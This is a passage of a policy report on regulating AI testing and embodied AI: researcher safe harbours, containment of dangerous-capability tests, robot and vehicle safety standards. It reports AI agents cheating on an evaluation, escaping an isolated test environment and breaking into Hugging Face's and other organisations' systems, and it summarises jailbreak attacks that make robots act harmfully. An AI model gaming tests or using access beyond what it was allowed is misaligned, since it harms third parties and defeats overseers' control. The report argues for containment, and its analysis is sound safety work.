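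The 2024 proposal has two parts. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Researchers must avoid harming users, protect personal data, report faults promptly and keep dangerous details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and restores any it suspends by mistake. A university or other trusted body could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse.

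For instance, if a university approved a researcher to test Tarnwick's chat assistant, she would send her hundreds of harmful requests through a known account. Tarnwick's filters could still block individual replies, but an automatic ban would not end the study. If she reported a fault and waited 90 days, Tarnwick could not sue her for publishing it.

These promises can waive a company's own civil claims, but they can't protect a researcher from criminal prosecution or from lawsuits by anyone else the test harms. Some images are illegal to generate, whatever the purpose. Companies could also approve only friendly universities, and attackers could pretend to be researchers. To address the last problem, Longpre and colleagues propose judging people by what they did, so that anyone who broke the disclosure rules would lose the protection.

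Companies have only partly adopted the proposed safe harbour. When Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven companies in March 2024, OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research and kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Under the 2025 EU code, signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators, subject to conditions. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt.

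American government protection for outside researchers is narrower. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a test for racial bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research, and the policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research into AI bias and other harmful output, partly because it thought the main obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers but doesn't cover outsiders who look for them. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have much better access than evaluators had in 2024, but that access depends on the companies' invitation.

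### When a test causes harm

Testing can harm people who have nothing to do with the product. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face arose during a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been evaluating its models' hacking skills internally, with their usual refusals reduced. The company's later technical report describes the work as "routine testing".

While trying to cheat on an evaluation, the agents got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. An alert in late June had already led OpenAI staff to discover agents misusing an internal service, but the staff on duty advised that the evaluation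 did not need to stop.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found six, about one in 23,500, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. These runs took place in or through an outside company's test environment, which had internet access because of a misunderstanding between that company and Anthropic. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. By then it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the incidents.

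Both companies had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the EU code requires signatories to give evaluators a less protected version for the same reason. Rules that require testing for dangerous abilities should therefore also require testers to contain the tests.

That duty should begin when testing begins. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a report due before release would have come too late or not at all. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center for Justice, makes the same general point that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. SB 53 goes some way towards this by requiring summaries of risk assessments for internal use, but those summaries do not keep an agent contained.

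A containment rule could require several independent barriers, a check of those barriers before each test, and live monitoring by someone with authority to stop the run. Contracts should state whether the developer or the outside tester is responsible for each barrier. The rule should also require the developer to review its records and promptly tell anyone it has harmed.

Anthropic now asks for much of this from organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Evaluations should normally run without internet access, and testers should confirm that each task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around it. These conditions are sensible, but a developer that sets them alone could use them to exclude a critical tester. A common standard would let either side appeal to it in a dispute.

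Containment also hinders testing. OpenAI accepted tighter controls "at the cost of research velocity". Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and had resumed them by the end of August. Tests without internet access are safer but less realistic, and a small university laboratory may not be able to afford live monitoring. Regulators could limit these drawbacks by applying the strictest rules only to agents with dangerous skills and reduced safeguards, since typing questions into an ordinary chatbot does not require an isolated environment.

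Congress has responded mainly with bills. One of them, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, including standards for records that nobody can secretly alter (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Since the bill concerns deployment, NIST would have to make clear that the standards also cover developers' own tests.

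Another bill would make leading companies build a shutdown switch that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). A switch helps only if someone knows it is needed, and OpenAI did not notice the activity until six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. In November, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, formed a group on AI safety. Its founders cited the incidents at both companies (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

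### What compliance costs

Money spent on compliance might otherwise pay for testing. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system that cost about €170,000 to supply, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. The total, €9,000 to €14,500, is between 5 and 9 percent of the system's cost. These forecasts predate the final law and its standards.

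At an assumed €100 an hour, the same money would buy 90 to 145 hours of a skilled tester's time. The tester could use those hours to write pairs of applications for Tarnwick's program that ranks job applicants, with each pair differing in one detail, such as a gap in employment, and see whether the ranking changes. If each kind of unfairness took four hours to investigate, the tester could cover 22 to 36 kinds. The money would not buy even the most limited audit of a frontier developer, which Brundage and colleagues priced at $300,000 or more.

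However, the comparison exaggerates the conflict, because some of the compliance money already pays for tests of accuracy and resistance to attack. Compliance also produces records that a tester's extra three weeks could not. If a rejected applicant complains two years later, Tarnwick's files can show which version ranked her and what the company knew about that version's faults.

The larger cost is the quality management system. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. At €100 an hour, the set-up cost alone would pay for 1,930 to 3,300 hours of testing, more than a full year's work for one person. A company with 50 high-risk products could spread the lower figure to less than €4,000 per product, while a company with one product would spend more on the management system than on the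 product. The AI Act lets the smallest companies meet some of these requirements in a simplified way. To help them find more faults, a regulator could offer shared record templates and free use of a secure test environment.

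## What changes when the system is a robot?

A regulator could lend the same secure test environment to many chatbot companies, because the environment is mostly software. Testing Tarnwick's home robot requires a real kitchen, dishes that can break and a person near the stop button. Engineers have certified dangerous machines for decades, but their methods depend on knowing in advance what the machine will do. Those methods are hard to apply to Tarnwick's robot, because customers can ask it for almost anything.

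### Robots with fixed tasks

A conventional factory robot repeats one task, such as welding the same seam on every car door. Engineers list the ways it could hurt someone, for example by crushing a hand against the workbench or restarting while a mechanic is inside the safety cage. They first try to remove each hazard by changing the design, then add guards or automatic stops, and use warnings for whatever risk remains. Finally, they check that the protections work.

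ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, follows this approach. Part 1 of the current edition (ISO, 2025) lists significant hazards and sets requirements for emergency stops, speed monitoring and limits on the arm's range of movement. It also explains how to measure the arm's stopping distance and, for one class of robot, its maximum force.

Many of these protections work regardless of how the robot is programmed. A separate controller that cuts the motors whenever the arm moves too fast will do so even if the programmer has made a mistake. A certifier can test that controller without examining every line of the program.

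ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people without a cage, limits how hard the machine may press or strike each part of the body. The limits draw on tests in which adult volunteers reported when pressure became painful. The specification treats the body as a spring that absorbs the energy of a collision, so ½μv² = F²/2k, where v is the speed, F the force, k the stiffness of the body part, and μ a combined mass for the robot and the body part. When F is the force limit, the highest permitted speed is v = F/√(μk).

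Suppose the force limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons, the chest's stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the person's effective mass is 40 kilograms. A robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms may then travel at up to 0.63 metres per second. If it picks up a 10-kilogram load, its maximum speed falls to 0.48 metres per second. The calculation is simple for a robot that always lifts the same part, but a home robot may be unable to measure a pan's weight until it has lifted it.

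The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of this specification. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the specification will later become a standard of its own. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be safe for working alongside people. The application includes the arm, its tool, the object it holds and the place where it works. An arm that may be safe beside a person when wiping a table with a sponge is not safe when moving a knife at the same speed.

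### What open instructions change

ISO 10218 assumes a workplace that admits only working adults. Tarnwick's robot will share a kitchen with toddlers, visitors and pets, and pain limits based on adult volunteers may be too high for a small child. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that ISO 10218 does not apply to consumer robots, though their makers can borrow its principles.

A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots, including those in homes. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that the standard emphasises reliable sensors and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor. But they find that even recent updates to robot standards do not deal with highly autonomous machines capable of advanced reasoning.

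With a general model, the robot's application changes with each instruction from the owner. Suppose Tarnwick's robot can perform 40 actions on 50 kinds of object in 20 parts of the home. That gives 40,000 combinations, without counting differences in what the people nearby are doing. Engineers cannot analyse each one as they would a welding task, and Tarnwick cannot say which ones its customers will request.

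Limits on force also protect people only from the robot's body. A robot could mix the wrong cleaning products without exceeding any limit in the standard. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and failures, makes the related point that when a model plans in words, its plan can match the owner's intention perfectly and still ignore friction, weight or timing. The same action can also be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, such as pulling a tablecloth off an empty table or off one with a hot teapot on it.

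The emergency stop, the simplest protection on a factory robot, can become a hazard on other robots. When an operator cuts the power to an arm bolted to the floor, brakes hold it still, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and may fall on the person who pressed the button. IEEE (2025) found that most existing standards assume machines that are fixed or stay upright by themselves. Even a stable robot may have no safe way to stop while lifting a pan of boiling water.

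### Attacks that end in movement

A robot run by a language model also inherits that model's weaknesses. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks that make chatbots produce harmful text could make robots take harmful actions. They attacked three systems: Nvidia's Dolphins, a language model for self-driving; a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner; and the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that used GPT-3.5. The attacks often had a 100 percent success rate. They described the result on the Go2 as the first successful jailbreak of a robot already on sale.

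Those models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence of how a robot with a current model would behave. But the experiments showed that training a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation was not enough to protect the people around a machine the model controlled.

Reviews from the next two years describe more ways to attack a robot. Perlo and colleagues, including Robey, warned in 2025 about vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. An attacker could arrange a scene that such a model treats as a dangerous instruction, even if the owner says nothing harmful. Defences that check only the owner's words would miss this attack.

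*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 500 papers and concluded that each added ability brings added risk. An attacker can do more harm by fooling a machine that plans, moves and remembers than by fooling a camera that only recognises faces. Many robots rely on the same few image-recognition components, so a weakness in one can affect products from different companies. Tarnwick could therefore buy a faulty component without making any mistake itself.

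These surveys show that many kinds of attack are possible, but not how often they would succeed against robots people can buy. Much of the vision research that Li and colleagues list used stored images or driving simulators. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity and standards.

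Better chat models should make robots harder to attack, because some of a model's resistance to manipulation in text carries over to the robot it controls. A certifier still needs to watch what the robot does as well as read its replies. Ma and colleagues describe attacks in which the model's words remain acceptable while its actions are unsafe, and a robot attacked this way would pass a test that counted only written refusals.

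### How well current models control robots

The danger also depends on how much a model can do with a body. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* gave leading language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and objects.

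The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano and fitted every part from a conveyor onto a cart. But across all the models, the robots got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. Tarnwick should not yet rely on the language model alone to advertise its robot's skill at loading the dishwasher.

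The results on physical robots are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF has models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate was 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

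Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks. By its measure, the relative ability of the best system rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Playground evaluates robot models for clients, so it benefits from interest in the field, but the XDOF results suggest the same trend.

A more capable robot has fewer accidents, but it can also carry out more of the harmful requests that a clumsy robot would fail at. In 2024 a jailbroken robot dog could walk into someone, but a jailbroken humanoid that can use tools could do far more harm.

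### Slow trials and simulated ones

A certifier would want thousands of trials before drawing conclusions about serious harm. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without an injury would put the upper bound on a robot's injury rate at one in 1,000 tasks. XDOF can run 480 trials a day on six workstations, so it would need a little over six days. Showing a rate below one in a million would require three million trials, which would take XDOF about 17 years.

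Testing many different tasks is just as slow. At 30 trials each, XDOF's workstations could test 16 combinations of action, object and place in a day, so testing all 40,000 in Tarnwick's case would take almost seven years. Humanoids can be slower still. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that a single handling task on a physical G1 took over an hour, and that the model spent about 90 percent of that time deliberating.

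Physical trials also damage equipment and can injure people. In the same research, a robotic hand heated up to 62 °C during repeated attempts to grasp an object, and an overheated torso ended both attempts at another task. Testers must use a dummy to find out whether Tarnwick's robot would strike a child, but a dummy will not run away or grab the robot's arm as a child might. A physical red team often has to stop the robot just before the moment it most needs to observe, whereas a text-based red team can let an attack succeed and read the harmful reply.

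Simulation avoids these problems, but its results may not carry over to physical robots. The joint team tested GPT-6 Astra on twelve simulated benchmarks and eight physical robot set-ups. On RoboDojo, a simulated set of tasks, giving the model ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9 percent, because it could notice a mistake and try again. On physical robots, a safety stop often ended the trial before the model could retry, for example when the gripper touched the table while folding a cloth. A dropped object might also be out of reach or broken.

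Most simulators also pause while the model thinks. The RoboDojo tasks normally allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but the model needed an average of 55 minutes of computation. To see the effect of this delay, the team built a simulated apartment where time kept running. The model correctly decided to turn off a burner once an egg had set, but the burner shut off about 90 seconds too late and the egg was charred. In another run, the robot left the refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table.

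Both errors depend on how the test defines success. The refrigerator was closed by the end, so a test that checked only the final state would have passed the robot. The team also points to an existing benchmark that counts bacon as cooked even if it has burned, and does not require the robot to turn off the stove. They propose tracking the whole run against deadlines, such as closing the refrigerator within one minute and turning off an empty burner within two. A certifier could adopt such rules because two testers with the same recording would usually agree on whether the robot met them.

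Simulated trials can still support a certificate if the certifier knows how far to trust them. Tarnwick could check this by running the same 200 tasks in simulation and in a real kitchen. If the robot failed 1 percent of the simulated tasks and 4 percent of the real ones, a million more simulated trials would not justify a claim about rare accidents. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* notes that simulation has predicted real robots' results on short tabletop tasks, but that nobody has shown this for long household jobs. The certificate should therefore state how many trials were physical and how closely their results matched the simulated ones.

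### Updates and flaws in machines already sold

When Tarnwick sends its robots a new AI model, the motors, joints and brakes stay the same. The certifier's measurements of the robot's force remain valid if a separate controller limits that force, but the findings about how the robot interprets requests or handles knives may no longer hold. A single certificate for the whole product would either expire with every update or cover behaviour that nobody had tested.

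Certifiers could issue the certificate in two parts. The hardware part would cover force, speed, stability and stopping, and would remain valid until someone changed the hardware. The behaviour part would name the model version and expire when Tarnwick replaced it. This works only if the model cannot change the safety controller's settings, which the certifier would also have to test.

The behaviour part should also say how the model is connected to the robot. In tests earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for that robot. Replacing the controller could therefore change the robot's behaviour as much as replacing the model.

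Someone other than Tarnwick may change the model. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, predicts that people may soon be able to connect a general AI agent to any robot. If an owner connects another company's agent to Tarnwick's machine and it scalds a guest, each company can blame the other. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the original manufacturer should still be liable when a new model runs on existing hardware, and want legislators to decide. Legislators could hold Tarnwick responsible for the limits its hardware enforces and the agent's supplier responsible for what the agent does within them.

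Hardware also makes it harder to publish a flaw safely. Before releasing their 2024 results, Robey and colleagues sent them to leading AI companies and to the makers of all three systems. But warning the maker does not fix every robot. Suppose Tarnwick has sold 20,000 robots and 90 percent of them install a fix within 90 days. If a researcher then publishes the details, 2,000 households still have a vulnerable robot. If the fault is in the camera, all 20,000 robots remain vulnerable until Tarnwick replaces the part. Ma and colleagues warn that attacks which alter a robot's surroundings may still work after software updates.

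If Tarnwick waited until every robot was safe, owners would go years without knowing about the danger. It could instead tell them immediately which task to avoid, switch off that function remotely where possible, and agree with the researcher to withhold the technical details for longer. Switching off a function is risky if a customer with a disability depends on it, so Tarnwick would need to warn such customers first.

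### The rules for robots

The main European law for robots is the Machinery Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2023. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) confirms that it applies from 20 January 2027, despite the delays to the AI Act. The amended AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products start in August 2028, according to Liu's *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026). For at least eighteen months, then, the safety of a new robot in Europe will depend mostly on machinery law.

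Perlo and colleagues note that the Machinery Regulation covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy" and addresses risks ranging from unsafe materials to entrapment. It forbids such a machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This limit is easy to apply to a robot that moves boxes along one aisle. Tarnwick could define its robot's space as the customer's home, but the task is harder to define. "Housework" would barely restrict the robot, while a list of twenty chores would remove much of the reason to buy a general-purpose one.

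Perlo and colleagues describe notified bodies as testing machines under the Regulation, but manufacturers may assess most types themselves. The Regulation requires a notified body for certain listed categories, including systems with evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. Tarnwick could avoid that category by using a conventional controller for its safety functions. This would be good engineering, since a simple controller is easier to test. But the model could still direct the robot to mix the cleaning products, and no notified body would have had to examine how it makes such decisions.

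Under the Regulation, someone who substantially modifies a machine after sale, physically or digitally, takes on the manufacturer's duties. But changes that the original manufacturer foresaw or planned do not count as substantial modifications, so Tarnwick has a reason to describe its future updates as broadly as possible in the original file. A regulator could prevent this by accepting only updates whose effects the manufacturer had specified and tested.

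For accident investigations, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call these requirements contradictory, but a company can meet both by keeping the data for a year. They also recommend a "black box" that records what the robot sensed and, if possible, its reasoning in the minutes before an accident. In a home, the box would record a family, so the law should also specify who may access the recordings.

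Standards for balancing robots are unfinished. According to BSI, the British standards body, the existing industrial robot standard does not cover the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots does not apply in factories. ISO has therefore been drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would mean publication in mid-2028, about eighteen months after the Machinery Regulation begins to apply.

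| Rule or standard | What it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines, including many robots | In law; applies from 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their applications | Published February 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industry | Committee draft, mid-2026 |
| European version of ISO 25785-1 | The same robots | In preparation since January 2026 |
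| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft, January 2026 |
| China's humanoid standard system | Standards priorities in six areas | Issued 2026 |

ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for balancing robots, also excludes homes. If Tarnwick gave its home robot two legs, the company could borrow ideas from the draft, but following it would not show that the robot was safe around children. ISO 25874 could help more, because *ISO/WD 25874*, from Albania's standards body, DPS, describes a document for both industrial robots and service robots, which people of any age or ability may use. But ISO 25874 is at an earlier stage than ISO 25785-1.

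In 2026 China created a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Liu reports that it sets priorities in six areas. It gives companies and officials a common plan for technical standards, which matters internationally because China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. But the plan does not itself certify robots, and Liu notes that the system does not require regular reports on where companies use them. Officials could finish a standard without knowing whether most of the robots it covers work in warehouses or in care homes.

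The United States has adopted earlier editions of ISO 10218 as a national standard, and RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) described work on an American version of the new edition. The standard is voluntary and covers industrial robots. Perlo and colleagues could not determine which federal body would oversee home robots, or whether it should be a new one. They doubt that laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms could evaluate a machine that reasons. State laws on frontier models do not fill this gap, because they mainly address catastrophic risk rather than injuries to one person, such as a scald caused by a robot.

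### Whether certification should be compulsory

Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety evaluations and certification before companies can sell embodied AI for public use. Each system would come with a "model card" describing its training, safety test results, safeguards and the settings it was designed for. Governments could then restrict the system to those settings and audit the manufacturer. Requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face lighter tests than a driverless limousine.

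The strongest reason to certify robots before sale is that injuries are often irreversible, and a manufacturer may be unable to repair its robots quickly. Buyers also cannot judge a robot's safety from a demonstration. Requiring every company to certify would protect a careful manufacturer from losing sales to a rival that skipped the tests. Perlo and colleagues expect the rush to sell to work against safety, though they acknowledge that competition alone might reward it.

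The main objection is that nobody yet knows the right tests, and a law could make the wrong ones permanent. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had designed a set of tasks to challenge humanoids, and robots beat it within months. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter required force sensing, but the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. If legislators had consulted him earlier and required force sensors for delicate work, they would have banned the camera-only method that succeeded.

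That example is a good argument against specifying a robot's components, but a weaker one against certification. Tests of ability become outdated as robots improve, but the force that breaks a child's finger stays the same. Limits on force, safe ways to stop or fall, protection against unauthorised control and records of accidents will matter whichever model performs best. Governments could make these compulsory first, while engineers still disagree about how to test a robot's judgement.

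A robot's judgement is harder to certify. Ma and colleagues consider one-off certification "fundamentally insufficient" for embodied AI, because a small change in the surroundings can make a safe action dangerous. Legislators could require a certificate for judgement that expires after a year, and let a technical body revise the tests without a new law. Until good tests exist, legislators could also restrict the riskiest tasks. Tarnwick might be allowed to sell a robot that picks up clothes but need further evidence before letting it handle knives, medicines or boiling water near children.

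Compulsory certification could also favour large companies, since small ones may be unable to afford thousands of physical trials. Perlo and colleagues themselves want the rules to stay limited in scope. A shared public test kitchen would reduce the cost and give every manufacturer the same conditions, though companies might train their robots specifically for that kitchen. To discourage this, the operators could rearrange the kitchen between tests and keep some of the tasks secret.

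Whoever revises the tests will need to know how robots injure people in ordinary use. Liu finds that no widely adopted public system records where companies use embodied AI and which tasks it takes over. Without that information, even a complete list of injuries would not show whether a robot was dangerous or just widely used. To interpret a report of 40 burns, for example, a regulator would need to know whether the robots had cooked four thousand meals or four million.

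## What do road vehicles show about incident reporting and approval?

Self-driving vehicles have the longest public record of any embodied AI. Since 2021, American companies have had to report many of their crashes to the federal government, and several now carry passengers without a human driver. The record shows how approval, reporting and punishment have worked in practice, though it has gaps, including the lack of mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate.

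### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards for parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, and no official has to approve a model before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, tests some models later, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. The federal standards do not cover how well a computer must drive, so a company whose vehicle meets them needs no federal approval for its driving software, although states such as California require permits.

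Europe requires type approval before a manufacturer can sell a new vehicle model. A national authority has the model tested and checks that the factory can keep building it to the same specification. A 1958 UN treaty extends this system to many other countries, which accept one another's approvals of the parts and systems that UN rules cover.

Type approval protects the first buyers better than incident reporting does, but European authorities approved Volkswagen diesels that were rigged to pass emissions tests. An approval from one EU country is valid in all of them, so a carmaker can look for a lenient authority, much as Tarnwick could look for a lenient certifier. Software updates also change a model after approval, so UN rules require carmakers to have an audited process for updates and to seek a new or extended approval when an update affects something the authority approved.

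The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must have audited safety processes, run credible tests and present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor vehicles in use, report on their performance and fit a data recorder, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

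China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the rules together as a "global technical regulation", a form that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A country that votes for such a regulation must start the process of adopting it but does not have to complete it, so American support does not by itself change American law. China is already writing more detailed compulsory standards, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

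The US federal government is proposing to remove some old requirements while it works on new ones. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described work on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA wants objective, repeatable tests of driving skill, but it is still seeking public comment on how to design them.

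Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for self-driving. The government must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles for judging this aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and senior managers can be personally liable. In 2025 the government planned small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027.

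| System | Before sale or use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The maker certifies its own vehicle; some states require permits | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| EU type approval | A national authority approves each type | Checks on production, new approval for some changes, recalls |
| UN rules on automated driving | Audited safety processes, tests and structured evidence | Monitoring and reporting by the maker |
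| Britain's 2024 Act | The government authorises the vehicle and a company answers for it | Investigations, fines and withdrawal of authorisation |

### Why road miles cannot prove safety before release

An approval authority might ask a company to drive its self-driving cars until their safety is clear. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated how far the cars would have to go. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

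A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the software was not to blame. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require about 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. These figures assume that the software stays the same. If the company updated it every month, the cars would drive only about 1.8 million miles on each version.

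Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still fail badly in a rare situation.

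Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) owned, had driven more than five million miles before its cars first injured a pedestrian, in October 2023. That record was still consistent with a rate of one pedestrian injury every 1.7 million miles, and it did not show what a Cruise car would do with a person trapped underneath it.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other evidence, such as simulations and tests of difficult scenarios, and that some uncertainty will remain at release. A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place.

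UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. The developer states a claim, such as "the car does not injure pedestrians at crossings", and divides it into smaller claims, for example that the car detects people at night, predicts their movements, brakes in time and responds safely if it hits someone anyway. Each claim needs evidence, such as track tests, simulations or an analysis of sensor faults. An independent assessor then looks for gaps in the argument.

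UL 4600 lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer must either address or justify ignoring. The developer also chooses measurements that would show if a claim in its safety case is wrong. The standard sets no required mileage or pass mark for driving. If the safety case assumes that the car fails to detect one pedestrian in a million and road data show one in 100,000, the developer has to revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. Developers learn more from limited mileage this way, because near misses are far more common than deaths.

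However, the company's own staff write the argument, and they may look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe. The UN's requirement for structured evidence has the same weakness if authorities check only that a document exists.

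### The American crash-reporting order

Since no safety case can anticipate everything, regulators need to learn about failures on the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named manufacturers, software developers and operators to report crashes. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before impact until the crash ended, so a company cannot avoid reporting by arguing that the software was not at fault.

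| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage expected to exceed $1,000, or less if the vehicle struck something or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

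The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, whether from its own sensors, a customer, a newspaper or a lawsuit. The company must report even an unverified allegation. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Before the current version of the rules took effect in June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. NHTSA also stopped requiring duplicate reports from several companies, monthly reports with no new information, and reports of some minor damage. The lighter rules leave out some useful evidence.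 If human drivers keep bumping into the back of a robotaxi, for example, the robotaxi may be braking unnecessarily, but companies no longer have to report some of those bumps.

NHTSA expects companies to spend about 19,000 hours a year on some 9,600 reports and updates, down from 31,000 hours under the old rules. It estimates that this labour will cost $2.4 million in total, or about $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects to cover. In 2026 it received 14 comments on extending the reporting order, most of them supportive, and left it unchanged.

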